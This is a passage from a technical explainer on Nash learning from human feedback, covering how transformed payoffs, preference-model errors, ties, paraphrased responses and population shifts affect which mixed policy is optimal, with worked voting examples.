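NLHF is therefore more diverse than RLHF only in the last row of the table. In the two middle rows, the model gives a different response under NLHF, but still only one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that both methods collapse in these cases, and argue that NLHF at least collapses to a better response. Their larger claim, that NLHF preserves minority preferences, depends on how often the last row applies. They prove that the last row almost always applies when there are many responses and people's rankings are random in certain ways, which is a strong assumption about people's opinions.

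### Transforming the shares

So far the payoff has been the preference share. Shi and colleagues ask what happens if developers first apply a function Ψ to it, so that the first player receives Ψ(P(y beats y')) and the second player loses the same amount. As before, the first player looks for the policy with the highest guaranteed payoff. The game may no longer treat the two players alike, so the results concern the first player's policy, and all of them assume no ties.

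The identity, Ψ(t) = t, gives the ordinary preference game. The log-odds, Ψ(t) = log(t/(1 − t)), give RLHF when the Bradley–Terry model holds, because the payoff is then r(y) − r(y'). The first player does not control r(y'), so it can only maximise the expected value of r(y). The log-odds version also makes sense when the Bradley–Terry model fails, so Shi and colleagues present it as a natural generalisation of RLHF.

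They first find the condition for Condorcet consistency, which means that the only optimal policy is to always give the Condorcet winning response whenever there is one. This holds if and only if

Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t > 1/2, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2.

The value Ψ(1/2) is the payoff when both players give the same response. To see that the condition is sufficient, let y* be the Condorcet winning response. A player who always gives y* is guaranteed at least Ψ(1/2). If the first player uses any other policy, the opponent can hold the payoff below Ψ(1/2) by always giving y*, because every other response loses to y*.

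A case with only two responses, where y₁ beats y₂ with a share of t, shows that the condition is necessary. If Ψ(1 − t) were at least Ψ(1/2), always giving y₂ would guarantee Ψ(1/2), and always giving y₁ could not guarantee more. If Ψ(t) were below Ψ(1/2), the first player could do better than always giving y₁ by occasionally giving y₂. The condition does not require Ψ to be increasing, so a majority of 60% could count for more than a majority of 90%.

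Condorcet consistency leaves open what happens when there is no Condorcet winning response. Shi and colleagues show that a Condorcet-consistent Ψ that is continuous at 1/2 always gives a mixture in this case if and only if

Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(1/2) for every t.

The inequality is sufficient because the first player can again copy the opponent's policy. Each pair of different responses then comes up equally often in both orders, with an average payoff of at least Ψ(1/2). By the same minimax argument as in the ordinary preference game, some policy guarantees at least Ψ(1/2). A pure policy cannot guarantee this much, because some response beats the one it always gives and brings the payoff below Ψ(1/2).

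If the inequality fails, the optimal policy can be a pure one that always gives the worst response. Suppose the payoff is the logarithm of the share, and the town adds a car park to the original three projects. In each group, 49% of people rank the car park first and 51% rank it last, so it loses narrowly to each of the original three.

Always recommending the car park guarantees log 0.49, or −0.713. If the opponent recommends the library, the pool and the bus line a third of the time each, recommending any of those three averages only (log 1/2 + log 2/3 + log 1/3)/3, or −0.732. So the optimal policy always recommends the car park, even though it loses to every other response. The logarithm falls more for a heavy defeat than it rises for an equally heavy victory, and the car park never loses heavily.

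The last condition concerns the Smith set, the smallest non-empty set of responses whose members each beat every response outside it. If there is a Condorcet winning response, it is the only member. Shi and colleagues call a payoff Smith consistent if every optimal policy stays inside this set. For a Ψ that is continuous at 1/2, this requires equality,

Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for every t,

as well as Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2. The equality makes the game symmetric, apart from a constant that has no effect on the optimum, and the first player can guarantee exactly Ψ(1/2). A policy that strays outside the Smith set guarantees less. The opponent can copy the policy but replace its responses from outside the set with ones from inside it, keeping the proportions inside unchanged. (If the policy never gives a response from the set, the opponent can pick any member.) The first player's responses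 from inside the set then earn Ψ(1/2) on average, and the others earn less.

The odds, t/(1 − t), satisfy the inequality but not the equality. Suppose three new projects form a two-to-one cycle of their own, and each of the original three beats each of the new ones by 51 to 49. The Smith set contains only the library, the pool and the bus line, yet the optimal policy under the odds recommends one of the new projects 38% of the time.

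The odds give too much weight to large wins. A two-to-one win pays 2 and a two-to-one loss pays 1/2, which average 1.25, while an even split pays only 1. The first player therefore gets a high payoff when both players mix over the same cycle. The second player tries to avoid this by moving to the other cycle, so the first player has to mix over both.

| Payoff | Always gives the Condorcet winning response, if any | Always mixes if there is none | Stays in the Smith set |
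|---|---|---|---|
| share, t | yes | yes | yes |
| log-odds, log(t/(1 − t)) | yes | yes | yes |
| odds, t/(1 − t) | yes | yes | no |
| log-share, log t | yes | no | no |

The last three payoffs become infinite for some unanimous preferences, so the table assumes that there are none.

Payoffs that pass all three tests can still give different mixtures. For example, in a cycle where y₁ beats y₂ 60% of the time, y₂ beats y₃ 60% of the time, and y₃ beats y₁ 80% of the time, using the share of wins as the payoff gives y₂ a probability of 60%, while using the log-odds gives it 63%.

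The continuity of Ψ at 1/2 also matters. Shi and colleagues show that a payoff with one value for any majority win and another for any majority loss is Smith consistent if an even split has a value strictly between them. The two values need not be equally far from the middle one. The failures above depend on a narrow majority having almost the same value as an even split, but this payoff gives a narrow majority the same value as a large one.

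### Learned preference models

These conditions also matter to developers who never deliberately transform the shares, because the network that estimates the shares in NLHF makes errors, and Shi and colleagues treat its estimates as a transformation of the true shares. These errors usually differ from pair to pair, so no single function Ψ describes them exactly. But the arguments that the conditions are sufficient depend only on each pair's payoffs, so they still hold if every pair satisfies the relevant condition.

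Much of the theorem therefore holds even when the network's estimates are inaccurate. Suppose the network correctly identifies which response each majority prefers, regardless of the order in which the two responses are presented, and outputs 1/2 when a response is compared with itself. Then the optimum is still the Condorcet winning response whenever there is one, even if the network's estimate for a 51% majority is 90%.

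To guarantee that the policy stays in the Smith set, the estimates must also be consistent. If the network estimates the share of y over y' at 0.6, it must estimate the share of y' over y at 0.4. True shares always add up to 1, but the estimates may not if the network reads the two responses in a particular order. Shi and colleagues point out that several preference models in use, including the one Munos and colleagues describe, do not guarantee consistency.

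Suppose a network estimates the narrow 51–49 majorities over the car park correctly, but underestimates support for the first response in the lopsided pairs. It outputs 60% when the true figure is 67%, and 25% when it is 33%, so the two estimates add up to 0.85 instead of 1. It still identifies every majority correctly. But against an even mixture of the three original projects, recommending one of them earns (0.50 + 0.60 + 0.25)/3 = 0.45, while recommending the car park earns 0.49. The optimal policy again always recommends the car park.

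A bias towards whichever response the network reads first can also distort the optimal policy. Suppose 51% of people prefer y₁ to y₂, and the network adds five percentage points to the first response it reads. It then outputs 0.56 for y₁ over y₂ and 0.54 for y₂ over y₁. If the developers set each response's score against itself to 1/2, the optimal policy gives y₁ 40% of the time and y₂ 60%. If they leave these self-comparisons at 0.55, the bias adds the same amount to every payoff and doesn't change the optimum, which is to always give y₁.

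One remedy is to run the network on both orders and use the difference between its two outputs as the payoff. Duersch and colleagues note that taking the difference between the two players' payoffs always produces a symmetric zero-sum game. In the position-bias example, the payoff of y₁ against y₂ becomes 0.56 − 0.54 = 0.02, which is the true margin. In the car park example, the differences all have the correct sign, so the optimal policy again mixes the library, the pool and the bus line.

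Taking the difference cannot help if the network predicts the wrong majority in both orders. This mistake is easiest to make when people are almost evenly split. In Liu and colleagues' four-response matrix, response 4 beats response 3 by 51 to 49. If the network reverses this one result and gets everything else right, no response beats all the others. The Nash policy then gives response 3 half the time and responses 2 and 4 a quarter of the time each. An error of two percentage points therefore cuts the probability of response 4, the Condorcet winner, from 100% to 25%.

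## Ties, and why a mixture needs at least three responses

Without ties, a mixture of exactly two responses always loses to the stronger of the two, so it cannot be optimal.

To see why, take any policy π that gives y₁ with probability q and y₂ with probability 1 − q, both above zero. Let s be the share of people who prefer y₁ to y₂, and suppose s is above 1/2. Then

P(y₁ beats π) = q/2 + (1 − q)s > 1/2.

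So π scores less than 1/2 against its stronger response and is therefore not a Nash policy. This holds however many other responses there are and however y₁ and y₂ fare against them. Without ties, then, a mixed Nash policy has at least three responses in its support, as Liu and colleagues note. Three can be enough, as in the example of the library, the pool and the bus line.

Because a mixture needs at least three responses, a preference game where "yes" and "no" are the only possible responses has a mixed solution only if people are split exactly evenly or there is a KL penalty.

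### When the number must be odd

Brandl (2016) proves a stronger result in *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*: if the preference game has only one Nash policy, the support of that policy contains an odd number of responses. The proof uses two facts about G, the table of margins.

The first is that G has determinant zero whenever the number of responses n is odd. Swapping the two responses in a comparison reverses the sign of the margin, so the transpose of G is −G. A matrix and its transpose have the same determinant, so

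det G = det(−G) = (−1)ⁿ det G.

For odd n, this gives det G = −det G, so det G = 0. There is then a list of numbers v, not all zero, with Gv = 0.

Second, when the Nash policy is unique, every response outside its support scores strictly less than 1/2 against it. This follows from a 1994 theorem by Raghavan, which states that if a response scores exactly 1/2 against every Nash policy, some Nash policy uses it.

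Now suppose that p is the only Nash policy and that its support S has an even number of responses. If we set aside one of them, i, an odd number remain. There is therefore a list v, zero outside these remaining responses, for which each of them has an expected margin of zero. If response i has a positive expected margin, we reverse all the signs in v.

Adding a small multiple of v to p, and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1, gives a new policy. None of its probabilities is negative, because v only changes probabilities that were already positive. Responses outside S scored below 1/2 against p, and the change is small enough that they still score below 1/2 against the new policy. Responses in S scored exactly 1/2 against p, because none can score more and their weighted average is 1/2. They score at most 1/2 against the new policy, which therefore passes the test too. The new policy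 differs from p, because v leaves out response i and so cannot be a multiple of p. This contradicts the assumption that p was the only Nash policy.

A two-response mixture is therefore never the only optimal policy, even when there are ties.

Laffond, Laslier and LeBreton (1997) prove in *A theorem on symmetric two-player zero-sum games* that there is only one optimal mixture if every payoff between two different actions is an odd integer. This covers any panel with an odd number of people who each rank the responses without ties. Multiplying each margin by the number of people doesn't change the optimum, and it gives the votes for a response minus the votes against it. These two counts add up to an odd number, so their difference is also odd. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021) states the result in this form, for voters.

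A short proof uses only whether numbers are odd or even. Suppose there were two different Nash policies, p and p'. Their average, (p + p')/2, is also a Nash policy. Let S be its support. By the averaging argument above, every response in S scores 1/2 against both p and p', so p and p' both solve Gx = 0 when we restrict G to S. Since p and p' are different and each sums to 1, neither is a multiple of the other.

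But the restricted table cannot have two such solutions. For any even number n of responses from S, the table of vote differences has zeros on the diagonal and odd numbers elsewhere. Its square has odd numbers on the diagonal (each is a sum of n − 1 odd terms) and even numbers elsewhere (each is a sum of n − 2 odd terms). The square therefore has an odd determinant, so the table's own determinant cannot be zero. If S has an even number of responses, only zero solves Gx = 0. If S has an odd number, dropping one response leaves a table with a nonzero determinant, so all solutions of Gx = 0 are multiples of a single one.

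The same argument applies when developers keep only the majority verdict for each pair, because the payoffs are then 1 and −1. *Reinforcement learning from comparisons* credits Fisher and Ryan with a separate linear-algebra proof of this case.

| Assumption | Number of Nash policies | Responses in the support |
|---|---|---|
| None | one or infinitely many | any number |
| No ties | one or infinitely many | one, or at least three |
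| Only one Nash policy | one | an odd number |
| An odd number of people with strict rankings | one | an odd number |
| Majority verdicts only, none tied | one | an odd number |

### An even mixture without ties

The second row of the table does not promise an odd number. Consider four responses with these preference shares, row against column:

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
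| y₂ | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| y₃ | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| y₄ | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

No two responses tie, and each loses to at least one other. Every column adds up to 2, so a policy that gives each response a quarter of the time scores 1/2 against each of the four. That makes it a Nash policy with an even number of responses.

Like the uniform policy, the policies (3, 0, 2, 1)/6 and (0, 3, 1, 2)/6 score 1/2 against every response, and so does any mixture of the two. The uniform policy is the point halfway between them.

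Twenty people with strict rankings can produce these shares. If one person ranks the responses y₁, y₂, y₃, y₄ and another ranks them y₄, y₃, y₁, y₂, then y₁ gets two more votes than y₂, and their votes cancel on every other pair of responses. Ten such pairs of people, with the labels changed as needed, produce the whole table. By the theorem of Laffond and colleagues, an odd number of people with strict rankings could not produce it.

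The example depends on an exact coincidence among the margins. If the share preferring y₁ to y₂ rises from 55% to 55.5%, the only Nash policy is (3, 0, 2, 1)/6. If it falls to 54.5%, the only one is (0, 3, 1, 2)/6. Moving from 54.5% to 55.5% in this one comparison raises the probability of y₁ from 0 to 1/2 and lowers that of y₂ from 1/2 to 0.

Such coincidences are rare. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* shows that any population with several Nash policies has others arbitrarily close to it with only one, and that a population with only one still has only one after any sufficiently small change. Brandl adds that margins drawn from any continuous joint distribution give a unique Nash policy with probability 1. But language models are trained on judgements from finite panels, and on responses that may be equivalent by design, so ties deserve more attention than these results suggest.

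### What a tie permits

Zhou (2026), in *Equilibrium Fluctuations and Exact Ties in Random Matrix Games*, gives an example in which one tie changes the size of the optimal mixture. The payoffs, row against column, depend on a number t:

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0 | t | −1 | 2 |
| y₂ | −t | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| y₃ | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| y₄ | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing every entry by 10 turns the payoffs into possible margins without changing the optimum. For example, response 3 then beats response 1 by 55 to 45.

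At t = 0, y₁ and y₂ tie. Neither is optimal alone, because y₃ beats y₁ and y₄ beats y₂. Now suppose a policy gives y₁ with probability s and y₂ otherwise. The payoff of y₃ against this policy is s − 2(1 − s), which is at most zero when s is at most 2/3. The payoff of y₄ is −2s + (1 − s), which is at most zero when s is at least 1/3. So every such mixture with s from 1/3 to 2/3 is optimal.

For any t above 0, however small, the only optimum is (2, 1, t, 0)/(3 + t). To derive this, let q be an optimal policy, so that no response has a positive payoff against it. For y₃ this means that q₁ ≤ 2q₂. Adding twice the condition for y₁ to the condition for y₂ gives

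t(2q₂ − q₁) + 3q₄ ≤ 0.

Neither term can be negative, so both are zero. This gives q₄ = 0 and q₁ = 2q₂. The condition for y₁ then requires q₃ ≥ tq₂, and the condition for y₂ requires q₃ ≤ tq₂. So q₃ = tq₂, which leaves only the stated policy.

Once y₁ has even a slight majority over y₂, a mixture of those two loses to y₁. The policy therefore also needs y₃, which beats y₁, but only with a small probability. At t = 0.01, which is a majority of 50.05% with the scaling above, y₃ gets 0.3% of the probability. The mixture then contains three responses, but its effective number of responses is only 1.8.

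If t is slightly negative, y₁ swaps places with y₂, and y₃ with y₄, so the optimum becomes (1, 2, 0, |t|)/(3 + |t|). The probability of y₁ jumps from about two thirds to about one third when the majority between y₁ and y₂ changes direction.

Responses 3 and 4 tie at every value of t, but this does no harm. The proof of the three-response minimum rules out only mixtures of two responses that do not tie with each other, so a tie elsewhere among the responses may not matter.

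### Ties in human judgements

Liu and colleagues argue that a more precise comparison can break any tie. They also rely on panels with an odd number of labellers, but this rules out ties only if every labeller has a strict preference. If one of three labellers is indifferent and the other two disagree, counting the indifferent labeller as half a vote for each side gives each response a share of exactly 1/2.

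A panel with an even number of members can tie often, even when the population has a clear preference. If 60% of people prefer y₁, a panel of two splits evenly 48% of the time, a panel of four 35% and a panel of ten 20%. These ties arise from sampling, and an exact tie in a population of millions with strict preferences would be very unlikely.

Indifference is a more important source of ties. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied three sets of comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and pick the better answer or declare a draw. Between 30% and 40% of each set were draws. They had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 of the questions and found that draws were 37% more likely than average on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. This fits the obvious explanation that both models often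 give the right answer.

The rate also depends on what people are asked to judge. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for automated judges, human annotators called two responses equal in overall quality from 2% of the time in Hindi to 33.5% in Urdu. On safety, they called them equal at least 85% of the time in all seven languages, presumably because most of the responses were harmless.

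A draw in this sense is one person's verdict, while the no-tie assumption is about the whole population. If 40% of people call two responses equal, 31% prefer the first and 29% prefer the second, the first has a share of 0.51 and there is no tie. Indifference alone only shrinks the margin, unless nearly everyone is indifferent for the same reason, for example because both answers are correct. It then produces an exact tie.

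*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that draws in Chatbot Arena were more common between closely matched models. Among pairs of models with a margin of at most 0.1, the median draw rate was 21.1%. Tang and colleagues, by contrast, found that the gap between two models' ratings did little to predict whether a comparison would end in a draw. Neither result shows how often two particular responses tie, because Arena users normally judge answers to questions that nobody else has asked.

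Developers can discard draws or count each one as half a vote for each side. Both methods give the same majorities but different margins, so the choice can change the mixture. Suppose half of the population in the library example becomes indifferent between the pool and the bus line, while the rest still prefer the pool by two to one. If developers discard the draws, the Nash policy recommends each project a third of the time. If they count draws as half votes, the margin between the pool and the bus line halves, and the policy recommends the library 20% of the time and each of the others 40%.

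Many annotation forms don't let people mark a tie. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that this need not distort the shares, because if indifferent people choose at random, each response receives half of their votes on average, as the theory requires. But a small panel doesn't reproduce this average, since three indifferent people will still produce a majority of at least two to one. The data then contain no ties, and training has a unique optimum in which random votes count as preferences. If both answers are equally good and beat everything else, this optimum excludes one of them only because of those random votes.

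### Paraphrases

Voting theorists call options clones when every voter ranks them next to each other, like the two wordings of the library recommendation in the earlier example. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* uses a rule for clones called composition-consistency. It requires that a group of clones receive the same total probability as a single option would in its place, and that this total be divided among them as if they were the only options.

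If the library recommendation comes in ten wordings that nobody can tell apart, the Nash policy still recommends the library a third of the time, and any division of that third among the ten wordings is optimal. The support can therefore contain from three to twelve responses without changing the advice. If the recommendation instead comes in three wordings that form their own symmetric majority cycle, each wording gets a ninth of the probability and the support has five responses.

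Reward maximisation doesn't have this protection. In the original library example, all three projects had equal average shares. Suppose we add a second wording of the pool recommendation, everyone is indifferent between the two wordings, and the data contain equally many comparisons of each pair. The library's average share then rises to 0.54, because it now beats two opponents instead of one. The pool stays at 0.50 and the bus line falls to 0.46. Adding the second wording therefore makes a model that maximises the fitted reward always recommend the library.

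Halpern and colleagues warn that the number of variants in the training data often reflects how developers sampled and filtered the responses. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that, in reward learning, adding a response very close to an existing one should not significantly change the rewards. It concedes that this requirement is not always desirable when the dataset is unrepresentative, since the additional data may be worth learning from.

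Real paraphrases rarely meet the strict definition of clones. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires only that the new variant does no better than the original against any opponent. It proves that adding such a variant leaves the probabilities of all unrelated options unchanged under a generalisation of maximal lotteries. The main step of the proof also works for the Nash policy itself. If a Nash policy uses the variant, moving the variant's probability to the original maintains or raises the score against every opponent, so the result is still a Nash policy, and it remains one if we delete the variant.

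The difficult case is a variant that does better against some opponents and worse against others. Suppose the model can recommend the library briefly or in detail, or recommend the pool, and that

- 51% of people prefer the brief library answer to the pool,
- 51% prefer the pool to the detailed library answer, and
- 70% prefer the detailed library answer to the brief one.

Without the detailed answer, the Nash policy always recommends the library. When the detailed answer, a better-liked version of the library answer, is added, the policy recommends the pool 91% of the time and gives each library answer about 4.5% of the time. The three responses in this mixture make only two different recommendations, which can happen when the town is so evenly divided that the wording decides which answer the majority prefers.

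### Which optimum the training selects

When several policies are optimal, the preference game doesn't determine which one to use, so the choice depends on the method used to solve it. Linear programming can find a Nash policy for a small table of shares. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, stops at a corner of the set of optima. In the four-response example without ties, it would return one of the two policies that randomise over three responses, and never the uniform one.

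A small KL penalty makes a different choice. Let π_τ be the Nash policy of the penalised game and p any Nash policy of the original. Since π_τ scores at least 1/2 in the penalised game,

P(π_τ beats p) − τ KL(π_τ, π_ref) + τ KL(p, π_ref) ≥ 1/2.

No policy beats p on average, so the first term is at most 1/2. Therefore KL(π_τ, π_ref) is at most KL(p, π_ref). As τ falls to zero, the penalised policy approaches a Nash policy of the original game. By this inequality, that limit is the Nash policy closest to the reference model.

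In Zhou's example at t = 0, the limit gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability if the reference model is uniform. If the reference model strongly favours y₁, the limit gives y₁ a probability of two thirds, the most it gets under any optimal policy. In the four-response example without ties, the limit gives all four responses some probability, provided the reference model does, because the KL divergence falls steeply as a probability rises from zero.

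The most practical case of a tie is between equally correct answers. If people are indifferent among all correct answers to a mathematics problem and prefer each of them to any wrong one, every policy that gives only correct answers is optimal, from a single memorised solution to an even spread over thousands. With a penalty, two answers that are preferred by the same share of people against every alternative keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the reference model, as they do under RLHF when their rewards are equal. Variety among correct answers therefore comes from earlier stages of training. Preference data of this kind can't create that variety and is no reason to remove it.

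### Small changes in the population

Munos and colleagues argued that the Nash policy is less sensitive than RLHF to small changes in who is asked. This holds in the library example, but not near a tie. Khalaf and colleagues illustrate the problem with English-speaking and Spanish-speaking users who compare three language models, and the arithmetic is the same for three responses.

Among English speakers, option 1 beats options 2 and 3, and option 2 beats option 3, each time by 80 to 20. Among Spanish speakers, option 3 beats option 1 by 80 to 20, and the other two results are the same, so there is a cycle. The optimal policy depends on the proportion of English speakers:

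| English speakers | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 40% | 45.5% | 9.1% | 45.5% |
| 49% | 49.5% | 1.0% | 49.5% |
| 51% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Between 49% and 51%, option 3's probability drops from almost half to zero. At exactly 50%, options 1 and 3 tie, and any policy that splits its probability between them and gives option 1 at least half is optimal. The optimum changes continuously wherever it is unique, so it can jump only at populations with several optima, like this one.

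The jump does less harm than it seems to. A developer who used the policy for 49% when the true figure was 51% would still score at least 0.494 against every option. More generally, if every estimated share is within ε of the true one, a policy that scores at least 1/2 against each response on the estimated shares scores at least 1/2 − ε on the true shares. Errors in the data can therefore make the probabilities in a mixture almost meaningless while barely affecting the policy's average performance.

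An average can still hide a bad result for one group. Khalaf and colleagues grouped users of LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) by the language of their prompts. For the five pairs of models with the most disagreement, two randomly drawn language groups preferred opposite models between 42% and 47% of the time. Yet the maximal lottery for the pooled data put all its probability on a single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

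A robust lottery maximises the worst score over a range of possible population mixes. With the widest range, it spread its probability over four models. Its win rate on held-out votes differed from its win rate on the data used to compute it by about two percentage points, compared with six for the maximal lottery. The worst-served groups did better, while the best-served groups did slightly worse.

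This objective also removes the need for at least three responses. Suppose one group prefers y₁ to y₂ by 80 to 20 and another prefers y₂ by the same margin. If the developer wants the best guarantee whatever the sizes of the two groups, the only optimal policy is to give each response half the time.

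## Which responses receive probability, and how much

When no response beats all the others, the Nash policy is a mixture, but it need not include every response, and it may give very little probability to most of those it includes. Which response the majority prefers in each pair is enough to rule some responses out, and the sizes of the majorities determine how much probability, if any, each remaining response receives.

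### Layers of responses

Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, the responses to a prompt fall into an ordered series of groups. Each group is either a single response or a set whose members all lie on one majority cycle, and every member of a group beats every response in the later groups. There is only one way to divide the responses like this.

The town from the earlier examples has one group if it considers only the library, the pool and the bus line. If it adds the park, which beats all three, it has two groups, with the park first and the original cycle second. If it instead adds the three new projects that lose 51 to 49 to each of the originals, it also has two groups, both cycles.

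To see why the division always exists, take the longest majority cycle among the responses. (If there is no cycle, the responses form a simple ranking and every group has one member.) Suppose some response z outside the cycle beats one member and loses to another. Somewhere in the cycle, a member that beats z is then followed by one that loses to z. Inserting z between them would give a longer cycle, which is impossible. So every outside response either beats every member of the cycle or loses to every member. Any response that beats the cycle must also beat any response that loses to it, since otherwise we could add both to the cycle. We then divide the responses that beat the cycle, and those that lose to it, in the same way.

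The first group is the Smith set, which is easy to find from a table of majorities. If s of the n responses are in the Smith set, each member has at least n − s wins and every other response has at most n − s − 1. We can therefore sort the responses by number of wins and start a set with the top one. As long as some response outside the set beats a member, we add that response and all those ranked above it.

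### Why a Nash policy stays inside the Smith set

The earlier argument about Smith-consistent payoffs covers the ordinary preference game. If a policy sometimes gives responses from outside the Smith set, an opponent can copy the policy but move the probability of those responses into the set. The opponent then scores 1/2 on average when the policy's response comes from inside the set and more than 1/2 when it comes from outside, so the policy loses and is not a Nash policy. Liu and colleagues prove the result this way.

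The proof doesn't depend on how narrow the defeats are. The Nash policy never recommends any of the three new projects, even though 49% of people prefer each one to any given original. A mixed optimum therefore preserves disagreement only within the top group. A KL penalty would give the other responses some probability, but only because the reference model does.

### A response in the Smith set can still get nothing

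Liu and colleagues also give an example with four responses that all belong to the Smith set, of which the Nash policy uses only three. The preference shares, row against column, are:

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| y₂ | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| y₃ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| y₄ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Response 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, 3 beats 4, and 4 beats 1, so the cycle passes through all four. Every margin is 1/3 or −1/3. A Nash policy needs an expected margin of at least zero over each response, which means that

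- over y₁: p₃ + p₄ − p₂ ≥ 0
- over y₂: p₁ − p₃ − p₄ ≥ 0
- over y₃: p₂ − p₁ − p₄ ≥ 0
- over y₄: p₂ + p₃ − p₁ ≥ 0

Adding the conditions for y₁, y₂ and y₃ gives −p₄ ≥ 0, so p₄ = 0. With p₄ = 0, the three conditions are the same as in the library example, so the only Nash policy is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0).

y₄ receives no probability because y₃ does at least as well against every response. Both beat y₁ by two to one and lose to y₂ by two to one, and y₃ also beats y₄.

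### Finding the policy by linear programming

The inequalities in this example are the constraints of a linear programme, a problem in which one maximises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. For n responses, the programme is to choose p₁, …, pₙ and v so as to

maximise v
subject to Σᵢ pᵢ P(yᵢ beats yⱼ) ≥ v for every j,
Σᵢ pᵢ = 1 and every pᵢ ≥ 0.

Here v is the score that the policy guarantees. Standard software solves such programmes quickly, and Khalaf and colleagues note that the solving time grows only polynomially with the number of options. Measuring the preference shares is usually harder. A table of 100 responses needs 4,950 shares, each based on the judgements of several people.

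We know that the highest possible v is 1/2, so we can fix v at 1/2 and use the programme to find other quantities, such as the largest and smallest probabilities that any Nash policy gives to a particular response. If these two probabilities are equal for every response, there is only one Nash policy. In the previous section's example of an even mixture without ties, the largest probability for y₁ would be 1/2 and the smallest would be 0.

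The programme needs a complete list of candidate responses, which a language model does not have. Halpern and colleagues explain that NLHF instead approaches the Nash policy through self-play, training the model against earlier versions of itself.

### The weights in a cycle of three

With three responses in a cycle, we can write down the answer. Let g₁₂ be the margin of y₁ over y₂, g₂₃ that of y₂ over y₃, and g₃₁ that of y₃ over y₁, all positive. The conditions for a Nash policy are

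- over y₁: p₃g₃₁ ≥ p₂g₁₂
- over y₂: p₁g₁₂ ≥ p₃g₂₃
- over y₃: p₂g₂₃ ≥ p₁g₃₁

Dividing each condition by the two margins in it gives

p₁/g₂₃ ≥ p₃/g₁₂ ≥ p₂/g₃₁ ≥ p₁/g₂₃.

The chain ends where it began, so all three ratios are equal, and

p₁ : p₂ : p₃ = g₂₃ : g₃₁ : g₁₂.

In a three-member Smith set, the Nash policy gives each response a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. All three margins are positive, so the policy always uses all three responses. *Topologically robust zero-sum games and Pfaffian orientation* (2018) studies larger games in which the optimum also uses every action, whatever the sizes of the payoffs.

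Under this formula, a response can lose probability when its support grows. Suppose each majority in the cycle is 60%, so that each response gets a third of the probability. If support for y₁ over y₂ then rises to 70%, the margins become 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, and the policy becomes (1/4, 1/4, 1/2). The larger win over y₂ makes y₁ a more attractive choice for the opponent, so the policy has to give more probability to y₃, which beats y₁.

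The sizes of the margins can also determine which responses the policy uses. Suppose the majorities in the four-response example keep their directions, but each is 60% except that 75% prefer y₄ to y₁. The Nash policy is then (2/9, 5/9, 0, 2/9), the solution for the cycle of responses 1, 2 and 4. Response 3 gets zero probability even though it still beats response 4. Its expected margin against this mixture is slightly negative because it beats y₁ by much less than y₄ does.

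### A mixture that is almost pure

A mixture needs at least three responses when there are no ties, which may suggest that a model with a mixed optimum gives noticeably varied answers. The formula shows that it need not. Take these four groups of people:

| Share of people | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 45.5% | y₁, y₂, y₃ |
| 45.5% | y₂, y₃, y₁ |
| 5% | y₃, y₁, y₂ |
| 4% | y₂, y₁, y₃ |

Then 50.5% prefer y₁ to y₂, 95% prefer y₂ to y₃, and 50.5% prefer y₃ to y₁. This is a majority cycle with margins of 0.01, 0.90 and 0.01, so the only Nash policy is

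(0.90, 0.01, 0.01)/0.92 ≈ (0.978, 0.011, 0.011).

Ten independent answers from this policy are all y₁ with probability 0.978¹⁰, or about 80%. In 100 answers, the chance of seeing all three responses is only 44%.

The effective number of responses measures this concentration. It is one divided by the sum of the squared probabilities, and that sum is the chance that two independent answers are the same. Here the chance is 95.7%, so the effective number is 1.045. A simple count of the responses in the support gives a response with 1% probability the same weight as one with 50%, whereas the effective number hardly changes when a policy gains or loses a very rare response. The table compares this policy with others that also have three responses in their support.

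| Nash policy | Effective number | Chance that two answers differ | Chance that ten answers are all the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 3 | 67% | 0.005% |
| (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) | 2.67 | 62.5% | 0.1% |
| (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) | 2 | 50% | 1.7% |
| (0.978, 0.011, 0.011) | 1.045 | 4.3% | 80% |

To measure variety in the advice rather than in the wording, we would have to group the responses by substance before squaring the probabilities.

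The almost pure policy does not obviously reflect what these people want. It gives y₂ only 1.1% of the probability, although 49.5% of people rank y₂ first and only 5% rank it last. It gives y₁ 97.8%, although 45.5% rank y₁ last. RLHF without a penalty would always give y₂, which has an average share of 0.65 compared with 0.50 for y₁. y₂ loses to y₁, but so narrowly that always giving y₂ guarantees a score of 0.495, only 0.005 less than the Nash policy guarantees. If one person in a hundred switched from preferring y₁ to preferring y₂, y₂ would beat y₁ by 50.5% to 49.5%, become the Condorcet winner and get all the probability.

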